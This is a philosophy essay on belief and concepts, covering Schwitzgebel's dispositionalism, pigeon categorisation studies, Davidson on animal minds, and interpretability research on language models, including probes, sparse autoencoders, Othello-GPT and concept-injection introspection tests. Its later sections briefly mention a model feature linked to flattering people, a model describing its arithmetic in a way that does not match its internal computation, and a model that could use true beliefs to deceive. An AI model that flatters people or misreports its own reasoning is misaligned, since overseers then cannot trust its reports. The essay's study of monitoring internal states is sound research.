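Ryle's approach has a present-day defender in the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has applied it to belief. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, started from personality traits. To be hot-tempered is to get angry at small provocations, to be slow to cool off after a fight, and so on, and there is nothing more to it. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is likewise a matter of fitting a pattern, which includes three kinds of disposition:

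- behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer;
- experiential, such as feeling surprise if the beer has gone;
- cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Joe may believe he has beer but deny it because he is stingy, and his stinginess excuses this departure from the usual pattern of dispositions. Schwitzgebel's account resembles Price's, and like Price, he did not try to explain belief in non-mental terms.

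People often fit only part of the pattern. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses *anarquista* as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. We may say that she believes the rule if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if we want to predict whether she will make mistakes when speaking Spanish. Geraldine sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, but she grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel held that both women are in between believing and not believing. In his view, once we have described what Geraldine would do, think and feel in various circumstances, "the case is closed", and it is a mistake to ask what she really believes.

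In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel applied this to Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet an insightful comment surprises her more when the student is black, and her bias affects her grading. Whenever she considers the question, she judges that the races are equal, but Schwitzgebel denied that this judgement is an "occurrent belief". We don't call a vase's breaking "occurrent fragility", because things that are not fragile sometimes break too. In the same way, a person can judge something to be true without having the broad pattern of dispositions that belief requires.

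He later called his view superficialism, because it makes belief depend on facts near the surface. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he imagined an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its insides differ from ours as much as they could while still supporting all the same actions, feelings and inferences. Most of us would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If someone insisted that the alien only "schmelieves" this, we would soon want a word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, and that word would be more useful than "believe" or "schmelieve". We care what our friends believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude.

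Block could agree with Schwitzgebel about the alien, which is much like Block's Martians, but they differ over the look-up machine. Schwitzgebel holds that a being with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer, which is why he uses a separate term, "belief\*", for machines. So he need not count the look-up machine as a full believer, but this is because it lacks experiences, not because its processing is simple. If a robot that ran on a look-up table also had all the right feelings and cognitive dispositions, his account would make it a believer, whereas Block would still say that the table rules out intelligence.

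### Do people store their beliefs?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that superficialism leaves out what psychology has discovered. They argue first from causation. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise produces no action without some event in the mind. If the disposition's basis causes the action, we need to know what that basis is. No area of the brain seems to correspond to a particular belief, so they think the best candidate is a stored representation that becomes active.

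Critics of dispositional accounts appeal to experiments. People asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups have to pick out the same cards, so the difference must come from how they think of the task. If the second group's representation of the task contains two negations, they have more to work out for each card. A dispositional theorist can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but that only redescribes the result without explaining it.

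Another of their examples is a 1959 experiment in which people spent time turning knobs, a quarter-turn at a time, for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying. People paid only $1 had to reconcile the lie with their belief that they were decent, so they came to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that stored beliefs conflict and change according to laws, often without the person noticing.

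The experiments, especially the one with cards, are good evidence that inner structures help to explain what people do. Whether believing *consists* in having these structures is a separate question. Schwitzgebel compares belief with extraversion. Psychologists might find the brain mechanism behind extraversion in humans, but a creature with a different mechanism could be just as extraverted. As for causes, he notes that we can say a glass broke because it was fragile without treating its fragility as a separate thing inside it.

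He also objects that the theory of stored beliefs creates puzzles that have no answer. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) gives the example of Cynthia, who knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She would also agree at once that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, or that there are some bottles in the usual place. If such statements vary in nine respects, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. Even if she had stored only one in a hundred, she would have ten million representations of the beer in her fridge.

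People can quickly derive things they don't yet believe. This is a problem for the obvious solution, that Cynthia has stored a few beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. For example, a number is divisible by three only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by three, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but few people believed it before they did the sum. Schwitzgebel also doubts that any experiment could distinguish Cynthia's stored beliefs from her derived ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose measuring how fast people answer, but the time it takes to understand the question also varies. They accept that recalling a little-used password may take longer than working out something new.

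This objection works against the idea that each belief has its own stored sentence, but it is weaker if people store information in several formats, as *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) proposes. Something like a mental picture of the fridge could cover many of Cynthia's beliefs at once. But a picture or map also includes facts that the person has no opinion about. A woman may know her town well enough to draw it without ever realising that the church is exactly halfway between the bank and the school.

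In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel raises a related problem about which representations cause an action. When Cynthia gets up for a beer, is it because she believes that there is beer in the fridge, or because she believes that there is Lucky Lager in the door? This may well be a false puzzle, because she would mostly keep or lose her beliefs about the beer together. The question of which belief Inspector Clouseau used may still have a good answer, since he could lose one of his two beliefs and keep the other.

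### Where the two sides differ

Some of the dispute is only about words. Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but the next morning he drives towards it as usual and remembers only when he sees it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that he believed all along that the bridge was closed but failed to access the belief. Schwitzgebel would say that he only partly fitted the pattern of someone who believes it. Both sides expect the same behaviour from Ben and can accept that his memory held the information overnight.

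The disagreement about Juliet is also partly verbal. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that she has two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, one guiding her speech and the other her quick reactions, whereas Schwitzgebel says that she is in between. They can agree about everything she does and feels. But the first description also implies that her mind contains two items that can change independently. If psychologists found just a loose collection of habits behind her reactions, only Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have to revise their account of her.

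In other cases the two sides disagree about who believes what. If the alien that recoils from dungarees has no stored representations, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view implies that it has no beliefs, while Schwitzgebel's view implies that it is an ordinary believer. The opposite case is a man whose brain still stores the sentence "the bridge is closed" after an injury has permanently cut it off from everything he says, does, infers or feels. If storage is enough for belief, he believes that the bridge is closed. On Schwitzgebel's view he doesn't, because he has none of the pattern of dispositions left.

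## Whether animals that sort things have concepts

Animals pose a problem similar to that of Schwitzgebel's imaginary alien. A pigeon can't report whether an idea of a tree comes to mind, or rephrase a thought when asked, so anyone who credits it with a concept has to rely on its behavior.

### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, of Harvard, reported that they had trained five pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. Herrnstein described the procedure in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*. A hungry pigeon stood in a box with a small screen and a key to peck. In each session it saw about 40 slides with people and 40 without, in random order, for about a minute each. If a slide showed any part of a person, pecking sometimes produced food. Otherwise pecking produced no food and could keep the slide on the screen longer. The slides came from all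 over the world, and the people in them could be near or far, facing any direction, and partly hidden.

Within a few weeks the birds were pecking fast at slides that showed people and slowly or not at all at the others, even when a slide was new to them. They were about as accurate as the experimenters. The people they missed were mostly hard to see. They sometimes pecked at slides of distant goats or telephone poles, which look a little like people, and of cars and bicycles, which often appear with people.

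*Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) describes three similar experiments with eleven birds. Four learned to peck at pictures of trees, three at pictures of water, and four at pictures of one particular woman, whom a photographer had followed from time to time for about a year. Each experiment used at least 1,600 photographs. After about 75 daily sessions, the birds had ten sessions with only new photographs.

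The experimenters compared every picture that showed the target with every picture that didn't. A bird's score was the fraction of these pairs in which it pecked faster at the picture with the target. Suppose a bird pecks 50 and 20 times a minute at two pictures with trees, and 30 and 5 times a minute at two without. It pecks faster at the picture with trees in three of the four pairs, so its score is 0.75. Random pecking would score about 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. On new photographs, the average scores were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 each for water and the woman.

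Most of the birds trained on trees correctly rejected a picture of celery and one of a vine climbing a wall. Most of those trained on the woman rejected her husband wearing her scarf, but wrongly accepted a picture of her child. When the experimenters chose pictures that they themselves found hard, nine of the eleven birds did little better than chance.

The birds had never met the woman, and evolution can't have given pigeons an inborn category for one particular person. Herrnstein and colleagues suggested that pigeons inherit a more general tendency to form some categories and not others from a set of examples.

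### What the birds go by

Price held that recognising instances is the minimal manifestation of a concept, so on his account these birds have something close to one. They also pass the first of Broad's two tests, but the experiments did not cover the second, which is whether a pigeon can think of a tree when none is in view.

A sceptic can reply that the birds recognised only colours, textures and shapes typical of trees. No single feature would have been enough, since celery is green and leafy and a bare tree in winter is neither. Herrnstein and colleagues proposed that pigeons respond to clusters of features, such as green leafy parts and branching woody parts, with no single feature necessary or sufficient.

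Later experiments suggest that birds often sort by only part of a cluster of features. Suppose a pattern can have any of three features and belongs to a category if it has at least two. A bird that attends to only one feature will sort six of the eight possible patterns correctly. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, reviewed experiments with artificial patterns of this general kind. In one, chickens saw patterns with five relevant features and quickly came to rely on colour, while the other four had little effect. Yet the chickens could sort by each feature when it was the only one that mattered. In another experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs of men's and women's faces, largely by their texture. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) thought pigeons probably deal with most complex pictures by reducing them to a few features.

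In a later version of the people experiment, researchers altered the photographs to find out what the pigeons were responding to. They trained four pigeons on 80 photographs, then cut the photographs into small squares and shuffled them. The pigeons still sorted heavily scrambled versions of pictures they knew, presumably because they remembered small details, but did much worse with scrambled versions of new pictures. The researchers also pasted people onto backgrounds from pictures without people. The two pigeons that had earned food by pecking at pictures of people also pecked at these composites, even when the person was new and the background had never brought food. The other two, which had earned food by pecking at pictures without people, responded at an intermediate rate. So at least two of the birds had learned something about human figures, not just scenery, though perhaps only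 a few details of those figures.

People also recognise trees by their leaves and trunks, so the birds' reliance on features does not show that they lack concepts. A better reason for doubt is that the birds only pecked in response to what they recognised. They may not even have seen the photographs as pictures of anything. *Training and transfer test to study the referential understanding of conspecific photographs*, a study of goats, describes an experiment in which pigeons had to separate photographs of birds from their own aviary from photographs of strangers. Of the six pigeons that had never seen photographs, only two learned to do it.

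### Same and different

Relations are a harder test, because things that stand in the same relation need not look alike. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues showed pigeons 80 pictures of a closed curve and a dot, and the birds had to learn to tell whether the dot was inside the curve. They still could not do this after 49 sessions. The experimenters then coloured the inside of the curves bright red, changed it to a darker red, and finally made it black like the background. After this training the birds had only limited success with new curves.

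Pigeons do better with "same" and "different", although here too there is a simpler explanation to rule out. In the 1990s Michael Young, Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons to make one response to a display of sixteen identical icons and another to a display of sixteen different ones. The birds could also do this with new icons. But when the displays contained fewer icons, the birds increasingly responded to different icons as if they were the same, whereas someone with the concept of difference would still classify even two different icons as different. Perhaps the birds were responding to how varied the display was. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is log₂ *n* for *n* different icons, so it is 4 for sixteen different icons but only 1 for two. It is 0 for identical icons, however many there are.

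In 2006 Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright reported an experiment in which pigeons judged whether two pictures were the same or different. After training with a set of eight pictures, the pigeons were right about new pairs roughly half the time, no better than guessing. When the training set had grown to 1,024 pictures, they were right about 85 per cent of the time, as often as with familiar pairs. With only two pictures, noticing variety is much the same as noticing a difference, so the appeal to entropy no longer makes the birds' achievement less impressive.

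Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik (2016) found signs of such an ability in newly hatched ducklings without rewarding them. Ducklings that had followed a moving pair of matching objects later tended to follow a new matching pair, and those that had followed a mismatched pair tended to prefer another mismatched pair. These results are good evidence that some birds can respond to a relation between things they haven't seen before, but they don't show whether a duckling can use that relation for anything else.

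### Judging, and knowing that one could be wrong

Geach tied concepts to judging. In *Mental Acts*, he denied that a rat trained to react to triangles thereby has the concept of a triangle. He thought animals' lives lack so much of what is essential to human life that it would be misleading to say they have concepts like ours.

Much of this is also missing from a baby's life. Paul Quinn and colleagues reported in 1993 that, after looking at a series of cats, babies of three or four months looked longer at a dog than at a new cat. This is the same kind of evidence as the pigeons' pecking and is open to the same sceptical explanation. If Geach's reason rules out the pigeon, it seems to rule out the baby too. He could accept this and reply that the baby will learn to judge, but then the baby only resembles the man who could swim if someone taught him.

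The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that animals without language have no beliefs at all. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, discussed the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To believe that a cat has climbed a tree, a dog needs the concepts of a cat and a tree. Barking up the trunk is not enough.
2. Having these concepts requires many other beliefs, for instance that cats are alive and can climb.
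3. Having any belief requires understanding that one could be wrong, and so having the concepts of belief and of objective truth.
4. Only creatures with language have the concept of belief.
5. So a dog believes nothing.

Davidson supported the third step with the example of surprise. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and is surprised to find none, realises that his belief was false. But a dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and starts to dig close by also seems surprised. Its surprise requires a conflict between what it finds and what it expected, but it is hard to see why the dog must also have a thought about its own expectation. Davidson's best reply is that people also say a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy a plane, though it only corrects its course. Someone who holds that the dog is surprised then has to explain how it differs from a missile, and can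 point to the much wider range of things the dog does with what it learns.

Davidson's requirement may also rule out many young children. In a 1983 test by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a second cupboard. Most three-year-olds say that he will look in the second cupboard. Some psychologists think that younger children understand more about belief than this test reveals. But if most three-year-olds lack the concept of belief, then on Davidson's view they have no beliefs, even though they can talk. Parellada noted a similar difficulty about people with language impairments. Davidson admitted that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between having no thoughts and having them.

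Observations of vervet monkeys suggest that an animal can have beliefs about the world without having beliefs about beliefs. Vervets have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. On hearing a leopard call they climb a tree, and on hearing an eagle call they look up and hide in the bushes. Yet a mother keeps calling in the same way even when she can see that her offspring has already spotted the danger. Parellada concluded that vervets have beliefs about predators but not about what other monkeys believe. He accepted that such observations cannot strictly refute Davidson, who would deny that vervets have beliefs of either sort. But someone who agrees with Davidson still needs a word other than "belief" to describe how a monkey that is ready for a leopard differs from one that is ready for an eagle.

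### From discriminating to classifying

In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), Allen and Hauser looked for a test for concepts that is stricter than sorting but does not require language. They distinguished recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. A person could learn to pick distributors out of a heap of car parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor does. Similarly, some ants can recognise dead nestmates without recognising them as dead. They carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but they will also carry off a live one daubed with oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off.

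Allen and Hauser proposed two signs that an animal has a concept:

- It can gather information about a thing in various ways and use it in a range of situations.
- It can change what it treats as evidence that something is of the kind in question.

People meet the second condition for death because, once they learn about resuscitation, they still treat a missing pulse as evidence of death but no longer as proof. Allen and Hauser imagined playing a vervet mother a recording of her dead infant's distress call. If she began to search, she might think the infant was only missing. If she had stopped responding within a few days of seeing it die, this would suggest she understood that it was gone for good. But as they pointed out, she might also have failed to hear the call or been too busy to react.

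The second condition is awkward for anyone who identifies a concept with one particular way of recognising things. If the concept of death were the capacity to recognise death by a missing pulse, people who learned about resuscitation would have replaced their concept rather than improved their use of it. Allen (1998), in *Animal concepts*, asked what it means in practice for a concept to keep its meaning while a creature's dispositions change. Price could answer that these people's other dispositions concerning death, such as grieving and expecting no reply, have stayed the same. A pigeon that has only pecked at pictures of trees has no comparable dispositions concerning trees, so if it began to recognise them by different features, there would be little reason to say it still had the same concept.

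In 1999 Allen suggested that we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept if it can tell some instances from other things, detect some of its own mistakes and learn to sort better as a result. He argued that an animal could detect its mistakes only by comparing how things look now with a standard that does not depend on how they look now. Parellada thought that vervet monkeys meet these conditions, because the young sometimes give the wrong alarm call and improve with age. But this improvement may not show that they detect their own mistakes, since they may be learning from whether the adults join in. Likewise, a pigeon that gets no food when it pecks at the wrong slide can improve without detecting its own mistakes. A better example would be a young vervet that began to give the eagle call, looked again and stopped before any adult reacted.

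There is some evidence that monkeys are sensitive to their own chances of error. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test and take a smaller but certain reward. They did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. They were remembering pictures, not classifying them, and they may have responded only to how weak the memory was. But they chose whether to take the test before receiving any outside sign of whether they were right.

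Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher at Zurich, agrees with Geach that having concepts requires judging, not just discriminating. In *Can Animals Judge?* (2010) he denied that judging requires language. On his view, an animal can classify things without words if it sorts them deliberately rather than merely reacting. A plausible example is an ape that hesitates between two trays, puts a nut on one and then moves it to the other.

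Glock's and Allen's tests probably exclude babies of three or four months, who look longer at a dog but give no sign of correcting themselves. They include a toddler who calls a cow a dog, looks again and says "moo". Allen and Hauser's first condition may also include somewhat younger children, such as a baby who hears barking and looks towards the door for the dog. These tests therefore allow concepts to develop gradually, and they don't exclude every creature that cannot speak.

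### Doing more than one thing with a kind

The pigeons in Herrnstein's experiments showed a single-track disposition, while a person's concept of a tree is multi-track. Several further dispositions would bring an animal closer to understanding what a tree is. It might recognise trees by the sound of their leaves as well as by sight. It might use that recognition for purposes it wasn't trained for, such as finding shelter or escaping from a cat. It might expect things of a tree that it couldn't yet see, and look again when they failed to appear. Evans's Generality Constraint would also require the animal to be able to combine what it knows about trees with what it knows about other things.

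None of these dispositions requires words, and an animal can have some without the others. Pigeons may have more of them than the experiments with photographs showed. Ahmed Belguermi and colleagues reported in 2011 that feral pigeons avoided a woman who had chased them, even after she stopped and swapped coats with another woman who had always left them alone. The birds recognised her despite the change of coat and used this to decide where to feed. This is better evidence of understanding than another thousand correctly sorted slides, which would show only that the birds were very good at one task.

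## Weights, activations and representation in trained networks

Researchers infer what a pigeon recognises mostly from its behaviour. With a neural network, they can also read every weight and activation, change any of them and run the network again. Chalmers, like Egan, placed a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations. On this view, a belief that Paris is the capital of France would be dispositional, while a judgement that France has won more medals than Australia would be occurrent.

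Locating standing states in the weights and occurrent states in the activations works well for what a network learns in training, but less well for what it picks up from the text it is processing. Suppose a long document begins with the news that a meeting has moved to Thursday, continues with ten pages about catering, and ends with a question about when to book the room. A language model's weights contain nothing about this meeting. The model computes activations for the first sentence, stores them, and uses them at the question through attention, a mechanism that passes information from earlier words to later ones. Until then, the information about Thursday is idle in the activations, like a standing state. So if occurrent states are active states, being stored in activations is not enough to make a state occurrent.

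### A direction, a value and the weights

Many researchers think that networks represent features of their input, such as being about dogs, as directions in their activations. Imagine a layer with three units, so that each activation pattern is a list of three numbers, and suppose that the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) corresponds to dogs. To find out how far a pattern points in this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

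- "The spaniel barked" produces (2, 1, 1), which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.
- "The bank closed early" produces (0, 3, 0.5), which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

If the feature counts as active above a threshold of 1, it is active only for the first sentence. The second number might meanwhile represent another feature, such as the past tense. Several features can therefore be active at once, even though a network has only one pattern of activations at a time, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon pointed out.

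The value 2.0 is at most a passing thought of dogs, not the concept of a dog, because it disappears when the network moves on to another sentence. The direction is a better candidate for the concept, Fodor's stored item, because it stays the same across sentences about dogs. But the same direction exists in an untrained network, where it has nothing to do with dogs. The direction for dogs can also change without changing anything the network does. If an engineer swaps the first and third units, along with all their connections, the network will respond to every sentence exactly as before, but dogs will correspond to (0.8, 0, 0.6).

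The swap does not change which sentences produce a high value or what the high value leads to. The weights determine both. On a dispositional view, having the concept is being disposed to respond in these ways, and the weights are the categorical basis of that disposition. A defender of the representational view can accept most of this and say that the concept is whatever item plays this role, just as a word remains the same word in different handwriting. The defender must then hold that a single item plays this role across many tasks, and researchers can investigate whether one does.

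### Reading features and changing them

Researchers can look for a feature by training a probe, which is a small classifier. They run the network on thousands of sentences, some of them about dogs, and record the activations. They then train the probe to identify the sentences about dogs from the activations alone. If the probe also succeeds with new sentences, the activations carry information about dogs. In the example above, the probe might learn the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the threshold of 1.

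A sparse autoencoder can find features that researchers did not think to look for, which a probe cannot do. It is a second network, trained to reproduce an activation pattern after passing it through a very large layer in which nearly all the units stay at zero. Since only a few units are active for any one pattern, each tends to specialise.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which roughly a hundred were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an identifiable meaning, though the researchers relied on Claude itself to identify it. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and sometimes to other bridges. Another was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers pointed out that someone can flatter people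 without having the concept of flattery, so this unit may correspond to a trait rather than a concept.

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it. In the example, subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) from (2, 1, 1) leaves (0.8, 1, −0.6). The value for dogs is now zero (0.48 − 0.48), and the second number is unchanged. If the network becomes less likely to continue the text with "kennel", the feature was contributing to its output. Templeton and colleagues instead raised the bridge feature to ten times its original value. The model then generated text about the bridge in unrelated conversations, including claims to be the bridge.

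Such interventions are necessary because a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. Suppose the output of our three-unit layer depends only on the second number. The probe will still distinguish the spaniel from the bank, but removing the dog feature won't change the output.

Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a real network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on records of the board game Othello. The records listed the moves but did not describe the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained a probe to read from the network's activations which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. When they altered the activations so that one piece changed sides, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. This is strong evidence that it was using the information about the board. Late in a game, however, when almost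 every empty square is a legal move, the network often computed its next move before it computed the position. A probe could still read the position from a later layer, even though the move had not depended on it.

Negative results can also mislead. A probe may be too simple to find information that the network uses. An intervention may change nothing because the network can reach the same output by another route. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compared the second problem to lightning striking a house during a kitchen fire, when preventing only one of them would not have saved the house.

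### Four conditions for a belief

Representing dogs is not the same as believing something about them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked what an internal state would have to be like to count as a language model's belief that a sentence is true. They looked inside the model because models at the time offered little behaviour to go on. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings. They proposed four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

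- Accuracy: the state should mostly mark true sentences as true, in areas where the model ought to know the answer. A state that marks "Penguins can fly" as true as often as "Paris is in France" fails.
- Coherence: the state should respect logic and should not vary with the wording. It fails if it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whatever the subject. It fails if the direction that marks truths about cities is useless for truths about numbers.
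- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its output. The state fails if researchers switch it from "true" to "false" and the model's answers remain the same.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a probe has found a representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones very well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had probably found a property that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Researchers can't easily exclude every such property, because they can only use sentences whose truth is well established, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online. Requiring coherence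 doesn't exclude them all either, since what most people in the West believe is also fairly coherent.

There is some evidence that current models do not fully meet the uniformity condition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction marking truth sometimes differed between positive and negative statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein included uniformity largely for practical reasons, because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody yet knows the right answer. A person could store beliefs about geography in something like a map and beliefs about multiplication in something like a table, and both would still be beliefs. A model that fails this condition may therefore still have beliefs, though they would be harder to find.

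The accuracy condition is also practical. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained entirely on plausible falsehoods might have false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain a model's success. So their conditions are better suited to identifying beliefs than to defining belief. The use condition seems the most important for both purposes, but it is also the hardest to test, because models can use the same beliefs in different ways. True beliefs would help a model that aimed to deceive people as much as one that aimed to inform them, but the two would write very different things.

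### More than looking things up

Some critics think that language models only reproduce memorised patterns, which would make them rather like Block's look-up machine. Yetman argued that memorisation can't fully explain what they do. A table of products up to 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, so a system that handles cases unlike those it was trained on must be doing something other than looking up stored answers.

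Othello-GPT seems to be such a system. Li and colleagues retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on games that included them. It made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent at best when no lines were left out.

Yetman's other main example is an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. They then reassigned the names systematically, so that each code had the wrong name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model scored 36 per cent with these names and 13 per cent when the names were assigned at random. Memorised pairs of codes and names would not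 have helped with the systematic reassignment, so the model must have learned something about how colours are related, even though it was usually wrong.

A critic might answer that models retrieve approximate matches. For example, a program could translate English words into French by comparing their letter pairs with those of stored words. It would translate the new word "kitty" as *chaton* because "kitty" shares several letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replied that such a program does have representations, since it compares new words with stored patterns of letters. The reply is fair, but the program represents only spelling and nothing about kittens, so a critic could readily accept it. The Othello experiments are more convincing because researchers identified what the network represented and changed its moves by altering that representation.

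Yetman agreed that success alone doesn't show that a system has representations. In his example, Maha is driving home when her partner phones to ask her to collect the children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street, or kept turning right out of habit and happened to pass the school. Yetman therefore counted an internal state as a representation if it carries information the system can use, using that information enables the system to cope with varied conditions, and the state helps cause the system's behaviour. He left open whether such states are concepts or beliefs.

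### A log of a system's thoughts

On Yetman's account, a system can have representations that it cannot introspect, so a network may be unable to introspect activations that researchers can examine. The situation is nearly the reverse for people, if Price was right that they usually have more evidence about their own beliefs than others do.

Chalmers suggested using this access for what he called thought logging, in which a program would keep a running record of an AI system's attitudes. During a chess game, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He suggested that the log could be limited to occurrent attitudes, because a system may have infinitely many dispositional ones. Anything that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is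 raining or Tuesday, and so on.

Present methods can't produce such a log. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each question. With sparse autoencoders, they don't have to choose the questions in advance, but these methods mostly find single concepts, and the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that plans to kill people and in one that is determined not to. A log would also have to distinguish the judgement that an earthquake has happened from the goal of causing one. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by using probes to identify names and countries in a model's activations and to determine which belonged together, for instance that Greg lives in Italy.

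### Can a model report on its own activations?

A model's description of its own thinking may not match what is happening inside it, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can produce plausible descriptions either way. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

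Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by placing known concepts in a model's activations and checking its reports against them:

1. He recorded the activations when the model received a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This gave him a direction for bread.
2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials.
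3. On those trials, he added the direction to the activations at one layer while asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
4. He counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept, and if the report came before any mention of the concept. Otherwise, the model could have worked out the answer from its own words.

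At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. Some of its failures were odd. When Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

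In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text of the conversation.

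Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. The models named the right concept at most 13.9 and 12.9 per cent of the time, respectively. They gave no false alarms in 80 trials without injections. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could tell what the injected concept was, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models do name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to produce that word.

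Even the detections need some caution, because under one of the stronger injections Qwen also reported, 29 per cent of the time, feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a general tendency to claim strange experiences does not explain all of the detections.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues argued that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They noted that a simple rule could print "my activations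 were altered" whenever the activation values grew too large. Such a rule would often be right, but it would not represent the system's state *as* a state of the system, which they consider necessary for introspection in the strong sense.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends a weaker standard, under which detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change, the influence is internal, and the model is not just saying the injected concept. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means, and a similar question arises for the monkeys that declined memory tests. But under either definition, a model that reports something odd and guesses "apple" would be of little help with a thought log.

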